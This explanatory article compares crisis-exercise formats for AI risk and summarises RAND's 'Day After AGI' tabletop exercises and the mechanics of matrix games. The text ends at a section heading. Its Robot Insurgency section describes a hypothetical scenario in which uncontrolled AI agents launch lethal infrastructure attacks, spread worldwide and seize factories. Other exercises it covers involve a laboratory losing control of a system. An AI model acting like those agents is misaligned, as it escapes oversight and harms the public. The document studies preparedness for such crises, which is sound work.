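# Seminar games, matrix games and free play in AI risk exercises that span several domains

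## What separates seminar games, matrix games and free play from a scripted exercise?

In a scripted exercise, the organisers write the events in advance, and those events happen whatever the participants decide, whereas in a seminar game, a matrix game or free play, the participants' decisions change what happens next. All four are formats for crisis exercises, in which people practise or examine their response to a hypothetical emergency. Governments, armed forces and emergency services have long held such exercises, and some organisations now hold them about artificial intelligence (AI). RAND, an American research institute, runs AI crisis exercises, and Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI.

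An invented case shows why the difference matters for AI. Suppose a health service relies on an AI system to forecast demand and route blood, oxygen and medicines to its hospitals. A faulty update throws the forecasts off, and some hospitals run short and cancel operations. Ministers blame a technical error, but few people believe them. A rumour spreads that a foreign state sabotaged the system, and patients start to avoid hospitals. Under pressure, the government accuses that state, which recalls its ambassador. This is a harm chain, a sequence of steps leading to harm that passes through more than one domain (a field with its own specialists). The failure begins in AI engineering and spreads to hospital logistics, public trust and diplomacy.

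No single specialist can judge the whole chain. An AI engineer can estimate how long the repair will take, but not how many days of blood the hospitals hold. A logistics manager knows the stocks but has no special insight into whether the public will believe a minister. A diplomat can say how the foreign government would probably respond to an accusation. But whether anyone makes the accusation depends on public opinion, which depends on how many operations the hospitals cancel, which in turn depends on how long the repair takes. If it takes four hours instead of four days, there may be no diplomatic crisis to discuss. An exercise on such a chain therefore has to combine several people's judgements in the right order, and it needs a way to decide what happens when they disagree or when nobody in the room knows.

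### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary is military. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a wargame as a scenario-based model of warfare in which the outcome and sequence of events both affect and depend on the players' decisions. The ministry preferred this wording to NATO's, which describes a simulation of a military operation and does not mention the players' decisions. A wargame need not involve fighting, and the ministry calls seminar and matrix games "games", without the "war", because they often deal with politics, economics and infrastructure instead. Cyber & Specialist Operations Command still refers readers to the handbook in *Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub* (2024), a guidance page it last updated in May 2026.

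Players make the decisions. A facilitator runs the session so that the players don't have to master the rules. An adjudicator, or umpire, decides what results from the players' actions, a task wargamers call adjudication. In a small game, one person often both facilitates and adjudicates.

The meaning of "scenario" is less settled. The Ministry of Defence uses a NATO definition, in which the scenario is the background story that led to the present crisis. The American *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) defines it as an outline of the simulated events that drive the players' discussion or actions. A scenario in the NATO sense can end where play begins, while one in the American sense may run to the end of the exercise.

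In American usage, the organisers of a scripted exercise draw up a master scenario events list, a timeline of the events they will feed to the players and the actions they expect in return. Each event that the control staff introduce is called an inject, and it might be a news report, a phone call or a hospital's request for blood. If the players do not take a key expected action, the control staff can release what *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* calls a contingency inject, which gives the players another opportunity to meet the exercise's objectives.

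A scripted version of the hospital case might schedule the shortage for nine o'clock, the sabotage rumour for eleven and the ambassador's recall for two. A player who published a frank and convincing explanation at ten would still face the rumour at eleven. A script is useful when a hospital wants to test whether its staff can ration blood correctly, because it guarantees a shortage. But the scriptwriters have already decided how a failure in one domain spreads to the next, and the players cannot show them to be wrong by acting differently. The Ministry of Defence accepts events lists as common practice but warns designers against pre-scripting the story.

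Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the exercise's purpose. Selway (2025), in *Different Wargames for Different Purposes*, a set of slides from the UK's defence wargaming school, distinguishes three purposes. Analytical games answer specific questions about a subject or compare variations on it. Educational games inform players about a subject, and training games teach principles, processes and skills. The Ministry of Defence notes that a game with one purpose usually has some benefit for another, but it repeats the American wargamer Francis McHugh's 1966 advice to pick one as the primary objective.

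In the slides *Wargaming Types and Methods*, Mouat, a British army major, adds a second consideration, which is how well structured the problem is. Mouat calls a game a "discovery game" when it aims to create knowledge about an unstructured problem. The hospital case is one if the organisers want to learn how the chain might run. If they only want to rehearse blood rationing, it is a training problem and a script may serve them better.

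### Three separate design choices

Wargamers often place formats on a single spectrum. Selway's runs from rigid games to free ones, and Mouat's from rigour and analytical precision to creativity and original thought. *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, from the UK's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, describes a spectrum from facilitated discussion through two grades of tabletop exercise to the full adversarial wargame. A single spectrum is useful to a sponsor commissioning an exercise, but it combines three choices that a designer can make independently: who writes the events, what the players may attempt, and who decides the results.

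The Ministry of Defence gives designers a range of ways to write events, from an open-ended narrative to pre-scripted events, and it lists this range separately from methods of adjudication. In an open-ended narrative, the organisers write an opening situation and the rest follows from play.

The action space is the set of actions players may attempt. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, distinguish quantitative games, where players choose among discrete types of move and the rules dictate the consequences, from qualitative games, where players describe what they would do and anything possible in real life is a valid answer. Their definition of a quantitative game combines two of the three choices, a fixed menu of moves and fixed rules for their results, which often go together but don't have to.

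For deciding results, the Ministry of Defence lists four methods:

- In free adjudication, adjudicators rely on their professional judgement and experience.
- In rigid adjudication, rules, data and procedures fixed before play determine the result.
- Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules but lets the adjudicator modify or overrule the outcome.
- In minimal or consensual adjudication, the players and adjudicators form a collective opinion.

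A game can let participants choose their own actions even when the events they face are written in advance. In HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about AI incidents that Hogan and Brennen describe, participants draw a random incident and then a series of random injects, and respond to each. They can respond however they like, but their response does not affect which inject comes next.

Philip Sabin's wargame of the 1914 campaign in the west, one of the Ministry of Defence's case studies, has the opposite combination. Its four pages of rules covered every possible situation without dice, and Sabin, as controller, merely applied them. But the campaign had no script, and its course depended on the orders that teams in separate rooms sent in over six turns. At the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst, officer cadets played a platoon attack in which instructors judged the outcomes from experience alone.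 Adjudication was free in that game, but the cadets could take only a narrow range of military actions.

So an exercise described as "open" or "flexible" may let players answer in their own words without letting them change anything.

### Where the five formats stand

The table shows the usual form of each format, but games do not always follow it. Selway warns that there are no fixed rules and that designers can combine formats, and the Ministry of Defence does not think it sensible to classify wargames precisely.

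| Format | Who writes the events? | What may players attempt? | Who decides the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted exercise | The organisers, before play | Responses to each inject, usually within the players' real roles | Nobody needs to; the next scripted event comes regardless |
| Informal discussion (BOGSAT) | The organisers supply a topic or an opening situation, and no further events need follow | Opinions and suggestions, with no duty to decide | Nobody |
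| Seminar game | The organisers write the opening; later events reflect the players' decisions, sometimes with injects | Decisions on the problems before them | A facilitator or umpire, mostly by judgement |
| Matrix game | Mainly the players, through the actions they argue for | Any feasible action that they can support with reasons | An umpire or the group, on the arguments, often with dice |
| Free play | The players' choices and the consequences that follow | Anything open to someone in their role | Usually an umpire's judgement, sometimes rules |

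A seminar game and a BOGSAT ("bunch of guys sitting around talking") differ less than other rows do from each other. Selway describes the seminar game as an argument-based discussion, often between experts, that elicits opinions and judgements. It goes further than a BOGSAT because it includes decisions and the adjudication of their consequences. In a BOGSAT on the hospital case, the experts might agree that trust in the health service would fall and then move on to the next topic. In a seminar game, the player acting as health minister has to decide whether to disclose the fault. The facilitator then rules on how the public reacts, and the minister has to deal with that reaction.

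The Ministry of Defence gives much the same definition but draws a stricter boundary. It quotes Rex Brynen, a political scientist at McGill University, who excludes from seminar games any structured discussion with no "causal interactivity, adversarial play, or temporal consequences to actions". Selway counts even the BOGSAT as a wargame, though the least rigid one. The label matters little, and the useful test is whether actions have consequences, because without them a specialist in one domain never has to work from the conclusions of a specialist in another.

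That test is useful for anything called a "tabletop exercise". Hogan and Brennen treat tabletop exercises and seminar games as the same thing. But a US Navy glossary, *Definitions*, reproduces an American government definition in which a facilitator presents a scenario and asks questions, and the participants discuss their roles, responsibilities and coordination. That definition doesn't require their decisions to have effects. Some tabletop exercises are effectively seminar games, while others are closer to a BOGSAT or to a script with pauses for conversation. The American doctrine adds to the confusion by using "seminar" for a session that introduces participants to plans and procedures, which is not a game.

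The Ministry of Defence defines a matrix game as one in which players must give several specific arguments for why a proposed action would succeed, and other players can argue against it. Players can propose any feasible action they can think of. The player for the foreign government in the hospital case might offer an emergency airlift of blood and argue that the minister could not reasonably refuse it. If the argument succeeds, the airlift becomes part of the story, even if the designers never thought of it. Free play does not require players to argue formally for each action. The same player could telephone the minister privately, leak the offer to a newspaper, or do both, and the umpire would work out what followed.

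Selway adds that rigid games need more data than free ones, because they constrain the players and the designer must understand the subject well enough to be confident in those constraints. They tend to give detailed results that an analyst can compare. Free games need less data because they rely on the players' interactions, and their results are usually broad and qualitative. Confidence in those results depends on having the right players and subject experts.

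This trade is awkward for an AI crisis. A designer could probably build a serviceable table for how fast hospitals use up blood, but a table for how far public trust falls after an AI system causes a shortage would be largely guesswork, and one for the foreign government's reaction even more so. The Ministry of Defence similarly recommends free or consensual methods for "soft" problems and rigid ones for clear, easily defined problems. The freer formats are therefore partly a necessity, and they depend more on who takes part than on the data available.

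### Two names with several meanings

"Matrix game" has an unrelated meaning in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. There it refers to a table in which the rows are one player's options, the columns are the other's, and each cell holds the payoffs to both. The analyst must fix every move and payoff before the analysis starts, whereas players in the wargame invent their moves and argue about the results. Hogan and Brennen call the shared name confusing. According to Wargame Developments, a society of wargame designers, the American designer Chris Engle published the wargame format in 1992 and built it on a matrix of words, such as "ambush", "morale" and "supply lines", which players used as cues for their arguments. Some authors also apply the name to games that settle outcomes from tables of resources, a form of rigid adjudication.

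Selway uses "free play" broadly, for the whole less rigid end of wargaming, including seminar and matrix games. The term also has a narrower sense, in which participants choose their own actions and events follow from those choices, without the matrix game's procedure for arguing or the seminar game's set questions. Only the narrower sense allows a comparison between the three formats. Free adjudication is different from both because it concerns the umpire rather than the players. Sabin's teams, for example, could choose any strategy, but the rules decided every result.

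### The Prussian origin of "rigid" and "free"

Rigid and free wargames both date from nineteenth-century Prussia, whose officers trained with a map game called *Kriegsspiel*, German for "wargame". Schuurman (2019), in *A Game of Contexts*, traces the change from one to the other. In 1824 Georg von Reisswitz improved his father's game by adding dice and tables that turned each throw into losses according to the troops, the range and the terrain. Officers came to find this slow and artificial. In 1873 Jacob Meckel gave the example of three platoons attacking two well-placed platoons across open ground. The attackers lost a third of their men on the way and arrived with equal numbers, and the tables still gave them a good chance, although in a real attack their morale would have suffered long before. According to *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*, an account on a US Navy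 website, many players also exploited the rules to win when they should have been studying military problems. Meckel kept the dice but let the umpire adjust the odds at each stage of a fight. In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois dropped dice, tables and detailed rules altogether. The umpire decided each result and had to defend the decisions in the discussion afterwards. Reisswitz's type became known as the rigid wargame and Verdy's as the free one.

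Both kinds let the players write their own orders instead of following a script, so the dispute was only over adjudication. Writers of the time also saw that the free game had a weakness, its need for very good umpires. Schuurman reports that they thought it might suit the General Staff, while regimental officers might do better with rules. Even so, Verdy's umpire had an easier task than the adjudicator of an AI crisis, because he was usually a senior officer ruling on other officers' battles, within a single profession. In the hospital case, an adjudicator with the same powers would have to rule on software repair, blood stocks, public trust and the mood of a foreign government.

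## How does a seminar game run, and what have RAND's AI crisis exercises shown?

A seminar game runs in turns, and each turn after the first opens with news of what the players' previous decisions caused. *Characteristics of a Seminar War Game*, an online guide to the format, says a typical group has no more than a dozen or so people, because players in a larger group may feel they have little chance to contribute. Everyone has to join in and question the others' reasoning, while the leader guides the discussion without dominating it.

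RAND's AI crisis exercises follow most of this procedure, and Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe theirs in detail in *Infinite Potential*. Each turn starts with a briefing, in which a subject expert presents invented intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. Players can then question the expert. In the hospital case, an AI engineer might explain that the blood forecasts have failed, and a player might ask whether hospitals can go back to ordering by telephone.

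The facilitator then leads a discussion of the group's goals, its options and what each option might lead to. The health minister may want above all to keep operating theatres open, while the foreign minister wants to avoid making an accusation that the government can't take back. RAND's players also receive courses of action from their fictional staffs, so they don't have to invent every option themselves. They finish by advising the president on how to respond.

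In the second turn, the players get another briefing and go through the same steps. The news is usually worse, but sometimes it just points in a new direction. Afterwards the facilitator asks the players to judge their earlier advice given what they now know. Some groups also do a backcast, in which they work backwards from the crisis and ask what somebody could have done earlier to prevent it or limit the damage.

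A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts who watched the exercise then compare the notes from every run of the same scenario. They look for the key issues on which the players' decisions depended, the capabilities the players lacked, and the prepared plans, or "playbooks", they wanted. Notetakers record needs that the discussion implies as well as those that players state. If the ministers in the hospital case argued for ten minutes about telephone orders, a notetaker could write that the government needs to know whether they would work, even if nobody asked for a study. The findings therefore include a good deal of the analysts' own interpretation.

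### The "Day After" method

RAND based this procedure on a method it developed in the early 1990s to study the spread of nuclear weapons. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, report four series of exercises for the US Air Force, in which 239 people took part at least once. They came from government departments, Congress, the armed forces, research organisations and the press. Groups of six to twelve acted as advisers to the president, and each group worked through three steps:

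1. In "The Day Of", the group faced a critical change in the nuclear balance, such as the Soviet government losing control of its arsenal.
2. In "The Day After", the same crisis had moved on and somebody had used a nuclear weapon.
3. In "The Day Before", the group went back to a point months or years before the crisis and considered which policies would make it less likely or less harmful.

Each step ended with a memo to the president. In the third step, the backcast, participants gave advice as if it were two years before the nuclear crisis, so they could propose new forces, treaties and plans instead of choosing only among existing ones, as they had to in the first two steps. Although the four scenarios were about the use of nuclear weapons, many participants concluded that policy should concentrate on preventing such situations. Some wanted a serious study of "virtual abolition", under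 which the nuclear powers would give up all but a handful of their weapons.

Millot and colleagues considered several other methods first. A review of published work would have covered only the few people who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. Questionnaire results would have depended too much on the wording, and percentages would have suggested more precision than the team could justify. They thought a two-sided game, with one group playing the United States and another a new nuclear power, would test participants' views against a concrete situation and other people's views. They rejected it because each game might take a different course, making strategies hard to compare, and because running the games would distract the staff from watching the players.

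In 1995 RAND applied the method to cyberattacks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise in which Iran threatens Saudi Arabia and the conflict spreads to computer networks in the United States. RAND ran the exercise six times in five months, revising it along the way. One main conclusion was that the government might not know whether an attack was under way, who was attacking or how. Thirty years later, RAND built an AI exercise around the same problem.

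### The Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND calls its current series "Day After AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but it commonly means an AI system that could do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. According to RAND's undated web page *"Day After" AGI Games*, the number of simulations has reached the hundreds.

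Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. The players formed the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of senior officials who prepare advice for the president, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Players represented the interests of their assigned posts but did not have to imitate anyone who had held them. They also had to assume that technology and world politics had changed little from the present, except for the changes written into the scenario.

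The first turn is set in late 2025 or early 2026, after a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. The players have to consider who did it, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

The second turn is set a week later. The players learn that AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own, carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

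The four groups of players differed a good deal:

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

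Nine of the twelve people in the third run were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth had worked in government, so a concern that came up in both groups is unlikely to be just a habit of one profession. But analysts, who came from RAND, universities and other think tanks, filled two-thirds of the places overall. RAND also invited officials from the departments of defence, state, the treasury and commerce and from the intelligence agencies, and deliberately mixed AI specialists with officials who had no technical background. Smith and colleagues mention no participants from the companies that run water and power networks or make robots, although the scenario is largely about those companies' equipment.

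### One attack and three incompatible responses

All four groups discussed who had launched the attack, and most of their other advice depended on the answer. If China had done it, the players considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, the players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they thought the United States would have to work with China to lock down networks before the agent spread.

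A government would find it very difficult to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close cooperation on a shared emergency. So whether its diplomats treat China as an enemy or a partner depends on a technical judgement about where some software came from. The sabotage rumour in the hospital case creates the same dependence on a smaller scale.

Players unsurprisingly wanted to know the attacker's identity, since the organisers withheld it in the first turn. The conflict between the responses is more informative, although the prepared courses of action may have steered players towards some of those responses.

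The players also looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was behind the attack. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These may be the most useful suggestions from the exercises, since a government could act on them before investigators had identified the attacker.

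### What the players could not answer

Every group wanted to shut down the machines and control systems most at risk, but the players did not know which ones those were, which infrastructure to disconnect first, or whether the government could organise a shutdown at all. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors, which includes energy but does not specify which power stations to take offline.

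Some players proposed shutdown switches, and a few thought these would have to be physical parts of the machines, because an attacker might already control the software. In two runs that included a backcast, players then raised concerns that switches in so many networked products might create security risks and threaten civil rights. They also noted that the government would need the cooperation of a great many manufacturers, some of them abroad.

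Molander and colleagues report that participants in RAND's 1995 exercises, by contrast, broadly agreed that shutting down infrastructure would not be an effective defence, and some doubted that anyone could do it during a crisis. The scenarios differ, since self-spreading software gives a stronger reason to disconnect systems than a human attacker does. But the same doubt about feasibility applies to both, and neither series could resolve it, because that would take engineering tests rather than more discussion.

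The players in Robot Insurgency had several other questions that nobody in the room could answer:

- They did not know whether more attacks were coming, and said that this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive action.
- They expected their emergency measures to harm the economy and society, but could not estimate by how much.
- They wanted to know who had made or owned the agents, and whether the attack was deliberate or an accident.
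- The agents did not communicate, so the players had to guess at their goals. They asked for research on what might motivate a rogue AI.
- All four groups wanted to counterattack, and their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They did not know what would work.

The second-turn advice in all four runs relied on coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. But players in one run pointed out that agents which had spread so widely would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications too, so the government might have no reliable way to reach these partners. An exercise on a harm chain should bring out links like this between domains. Smith and colleagues report this point from only one of the four groups, although it follows fairly directly from the briefing.

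Two groups discussed public behaviour at length. Some players thought the emergency might justify asking civilians to help, even by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. Each group agreed only that the government would need a plan for talking to the public.

Smith and colleagues used these results to draw up a list of seven capabilities and five playbooks. The capabilities include rapid analysis of unfamiliar AI models, secure communications, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI. The playbooks include rules of engagement for novel threats and a plan for continuing AI research during a cyberattack, because some players in every run expected that defending against AI would require AI.

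The list is good evidence of what experienced people would wish they had in such a crisis, but much weaker evidence that any item on it would work. Many players doubted that the government could respond effectively at all once rogue agents had spread as far as the scenario described, so they strongly emphasized preparing in advance.

### Viral Uplift, Two Moonshots and a simulation with a China player

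RAND's Viral Uplift scenario covers a wider range of domains. Another report with the main title *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to create, and it causes a pandemic. Several states and other groups then race to obtain similar weapons, so the players have to handle a public health emergency and a security crisis at the same time.

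Their advice depended on four issues. They debated whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. They also debated where the thresholds for escalation and deterrence might lie, and how to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress.

The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, ahead of any measure aimed at AI itself. That choice resembles the no-regret responses in Robot Insurgency. Early warning would also help against a natural outbreak, so a government could fund it without first settling the argument about AI. The players also asked for more intelligence work and closer monitoring of who was acquiring such weapons.

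In their published summary, Shenk and colleagues credit these conclusions to the participants as a whole, and Smith and colleagues do much the same for Robot Insurgency, so it is difficult to judge what the specialists added. The priority given to surveillance rests on expert knowledge if the biologists argued for it and persuaded everyone else, but it may only reflect memories of the last pandemic if officials with no training in biology favoured it from the start. A record of who raised each point, and who changed their mind because of it, would distinguish these two cases.

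Predd, Chessen and Smith ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times (*Infinite Potential*, 2025). In the first turn, US intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for government support because it has passed a performance threshold that it claims amounts to AGI. Players needed to know whether these technical claims were true and whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, but missing facts were only part of the difficulty.

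The players also disagreed about what to fear. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow Chinese progress or speed up American progress, while those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. In Robot Insurgency, knowing who launched the attack would have resolved much of the disagreement. In Two Moonshots, some disagreement would have remained even after a reliable test of the company's system, because the players were also weighing one danger against another. Their estimates of how much time they had also depended on how they defined AGI.

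All the players in Robot Insurgency took American roles, so they had to guess how China would behave. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation in which some participants played foreign actors, including China, while others played American bodies such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department. The institute, an American think tank, held it on 8 April 2025 at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Participants first heard an introduction to the institute's research on AI risks. They then received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system, followed by signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese discovery of AGI.

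A China player who knows the subject can correct the Americans' guesses about China, but the institute's short account does not include what the China players did. The institute concludes, in general terms, that current models of crisis response may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI crises.

### The second turn was already written

Within each turn, the RAND exercises run like a seminar game, but the move from one turn to the next is scripted. Smith and colleagues prepared both turns of Robot Insurgency in advance, so the players' decisions in the first turn did not affect the scenario they faced in the second.

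Suppose one group advises the president to send forces towards Taiwan, while another isolates the suspect data centres and telephones Beijing. A week later, both groups hear the same briefing. It does not reflect any effects of their choices, such as Chinese forces going on alert and Chinese diplomats refusing to talk in response to the first group's advice, or the agents slowing down because of the second group's quick action. Players may discuss such effects when the facilitator asks them to look back at their advice, but they never have to deal with them. Under the strict definition, which requires actions to have consequences, this would not count as a seminar game, and RAND mostly calls it a tabletop exercise.

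The script also limits what can be concluded from the results. In the second turn, after learning in a briefing that China was not the attacker, all four groups considered international cooperation vital, including cooperation with China. This is reasonable evidence of what such people would advise once they knew the facts, but little evidence of whether China would still cooperate after the United States had spent a week treating it as a suspect. Securing that cooperation might be the harder problem in a real crisis.

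### Why RAND keeps the exercises light

Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the US government to rely mainly on policy made in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises and want officials to have thought about some of those crises beforehand. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Because nobody knows which kinds of experience will matter, RAND wanted many different people to take part. A two-hour exercise that needs no preparation is much easier to fit into a senior official's day than a week-long one, and RAND can repeat it with one audience after another.

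A fixed second turn also gives every group the same problem, so analysts can compare answers across repeated games. Millot and colleagues rejected two-sided games in 1993 because they wanted this comparability. The Robot Insurgency runs are not exactly comparable, since the team made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between them.

One drawback of the format is limited time. Two turns in two hours leave at most an hour for each, including the briefing, or about four minutes per person in a group of fourteen. An expert can answer a quick factual question, but nobody has time to work out how a shutdown of the power grid would affect hospitals and then revise the plan. The group records the question as an analytic need and moves on. RAND gets a broad list of such needs from many people, but no detailed answer to any of them.

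RAND plans to use later runs to examine some of the items on its list. Players might be given the ability to identify an attacker quickly, or face a scenario in which the government has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. RAND may also ask players to criticise ready-made playbooks. These runs could show whether a capability that earlier players asked for changes the advice that later players give. To learn whether the advice changes the crisis, RAND would also have to write several versions of the second turn and let the facilitator choose the one that best fits the group's decisions. That would take more work and leave fewer runs of each version to compare.

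## How does a matrix game turn arguments into outcomes?

In a matrix game, players give reasons for and against an action, the facilitator or the group uses those reasons to set its chance of success, and a dice roll usually decides the result. Each new turn starts from the situation that the earlier arguments led to, whereas RAND gives every group the same second turn.

### From a hobby magazine to defence ministries

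Chris Engle, who invented matrix games, was a clinical social worker at Indiana University, according to *Matrix Games*, a blog post by the training company ShadowBox. He thought that wargames full of numbers missed the point. According to the rules of *Kazhdyy Gorod*, an introductory matrix game from Connections UK, a conference of professional wargamers, he wanted players to be able to act as anything from a single person to an entire country, and to bring in whatever they thought relevant, including culture and beliefs.

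Bob Cordery (2016), in *28 years later*, recalls that Engle outlined the idea in the British hobby magazine *The Nugget* in May 1988, before publishing the 1992 rules. A second article that July described two players who give opposing accounts of an event and argue over which is better, with a referee to decide if they can't agree. Cordery and Tim Price, another hobbyist, ran a game about the Peninsular War twice in 1991 with Engle's cue words on a pack of 54 cards, and found that players no longer needed them after a couple of turns. The simple pattern of an action, a result and three reasons survived. The matrix of words has gone, and Engle, in *Free Engle Matrix Games*, now uses "matrix" for the scenario, with its map, characters and central problem.

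Mouat has run matrix games since 1988 and later taught wargaming at the Defence Academy of the UK, which has used a matrix game on a cyber course. In 2017 Mouat, Rex Brynen and Tom Fisher published the Matrix Game Construction Kit, a box with rules, two complete games, and blank tokens and stickers for making new games. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a Ministry of Defence research agency, supported the kit's design and was still using matrix games frequently in 2023, according to its *Beyond the Matrix* (2023).

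The Game Crafter's sales page for the *MaGCK Matrix Game Construction Kit* lists the Central Intelligence Agency, the UK Foreign Office and the security planners of the Vancouver Olympics among the format's users. A sales page may exaggerate, but there is a public record of the Olympic case in a 2011 report by a Canadian defence research centre, which appears in Connections UK's *Ammo Dump*, a list of wargaming references. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on Intelligence Rising, describes matrix games as the most common choice when a tabletop exercise needs structured rules to adjudicate complex behaviour. More recently, Engle used the AI models Claude and Gemini to build four matrix games that people can play online.

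### One turn, step by step

The fullest instructions come from Mouat (2020), in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games*. A game works best with six to eight "actors", each of which makes one argument per turn. An actor can be a government, a hacking collective or even an earthquake, and one person or a small team can play it. Each argument goes through the same steps:

1. The player states one action and a measurable result.
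2. The player gives reasons why it would work, which wargamers call pros.
3. The other players give reasons why it might not work, or cons.
4. The facilitator weighs the reasons, throwing out repetitions and merging weak ones. A compelling reason can count double.
5. If good reasons remain on both sides, the player rolls two six-sided dice, adds one for each pro and subtracts one for each con. A total of 7 or more succeeds.
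6. The facilitator describes what happened, and it stays true until another successful argument changes it.

In an example from the rules of *Kazhdyy Gorod*, a police chief wants to disperse protesters from an industrial district and gives four reasons why this would work, including experienced officers and light armoured vehicles. Other players object that walled factories would shelter the protesters and that the district is full of things to throw. The facilitator accepts all four pros but finds both objections weak and counts them as a single con. The police chief therefore adds 3 to the roll and fails only on a roll of 2 or 3, which gives a 92% chance of success.

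Players can take only one action per turn, so they have to decide what matters most. Their organisations continue routine business in the background, but a minister who wants to both reassure the public and investigate the fault has to choose which to argue for first. Players cannot argue that another player agrees with them, because they can ask that player directly. Mouat leaves time between turns for players to negotiate, and recommends recording these negotiations in analytical games because why a deal failed can be as informative as the actions.

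A successful argument can have effects that continue for several turns. In *Kazhdyy Gorod*, the protest leader may argue that a popular event brings in new recruits every week. If the roll succeeds, recruits keep coming until somebody successfully argues that they stop. At the end of each turn, the facilitator reviews these continuing effects and asks the group what else would follow from the turn's events. Mouat recommends at least six turns, so that players face the consequences of their earlier actions, and no more than half an hour per turn. With six actors, that leaves at most five minutes per argument, including the objections and the roll.

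### Switching off the hospital system

Suppose in the hospital case a clinician plays the health regulator, an engineer plays the company that supplies the AI system, and a lawyer plays the hospitals' managers. The clinician argues that the regulator orders all hospitals to switch the system off, and that within a day every hospital is ordering blood by telephone. The clinician gives two reasons. Staff already rehearse telephone ordering in case the network fails, and managers have seen so many cancelled operations that they will be glad to stop using the system.

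The engineer objects that the system also holds the only current record of each hospital's blood stocks, so the depots would not know which hospitals to supply first. The lawyer objects that the regulator's emergency powers cover medical devices, which may not include software that orders supplies, so cautious managers will take legal advice before they obey.

The facilitator accepts all four points, which cancel out, so the clinician needs 7 or more on two dice. That happens in 21 of the 36 possible rolls, a chance of 58%. The clinician rolls an 8. The facilitator announces that nearly all the hospitals have switched to the telephone by the following evening, although several spent the night counting blood bags by hand. From then on the system is off, and anyone who wants it back on has to argue for that. If the clinician had rolled a 5, the facilitator would have used the objections to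 explain the failure, perhaps by saying that the managers were still waiting for their lawyers.

Suppose the lawyer is away and nobody else knows the limits of the regulator's powers. The clinician then has two pros against one con, needs only a 6, and has a 72% chance. If instead both objectors are present and the engineer also remembers that the depots have laid off most of their telephone clerks, the clinician needs an 8 and the chance falls to 42%.

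| Objections accepted, against two reasons in favour | Modifier | Roll needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | No roll | Succeeds automatically |
| Engineer on stock records | +1 | 6 or more | 72% |
| Engineer on stock records, lawyer on powers | 0 | 7 or more | 58% |
| Both of these, and engineer on clerks | -1 | 8 or more | 42% |

The rows differ only in which objections somebody in the room thought to raise; the hospitals and the law are the same in each. The first objection matters most, because Mouat lets an unchallenged argument succeed without a roll. It lowers the chance of success from certainty to 72%, a drop of 28 percentage points, while the second lowers it by another 14 and the third by 17. A group with no engineer and no lawyer would see the order work every time, and a plan that needs several such orders in a row would repeat the error at each step.

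The example also shows a weakness in counting reasons. Dice represent the uncertainty about whether the hospitals would obey reasonably well, but whether the stock records disappear when the system is switched off is a fact about the software. If they do, the order as stated is nearly unworkable until somebody copies the records, and a penalty of one is far too small. If they don't, the objection deserves no weight. For such technical questions, Mouat suggests asking an expert or a panel of experts, who must explain their reasons. A sensible facilitator would settle the question about the records first and roll for the rest. In this game, though, the person best able to answer it is playing the supplier, who would rather keep the system running.

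Objections about an action's consequences should not affect the odds. For example, a player might say that patients will suffer while staff get used to the telephone again, but this doesn't show that the hospitals would fail to carry out the order. Mouat takes such an objection as a sign that the players have accepted the action, and advises the facilitator to move the discussion on to how good or bad the result would be.

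### Reading the dice

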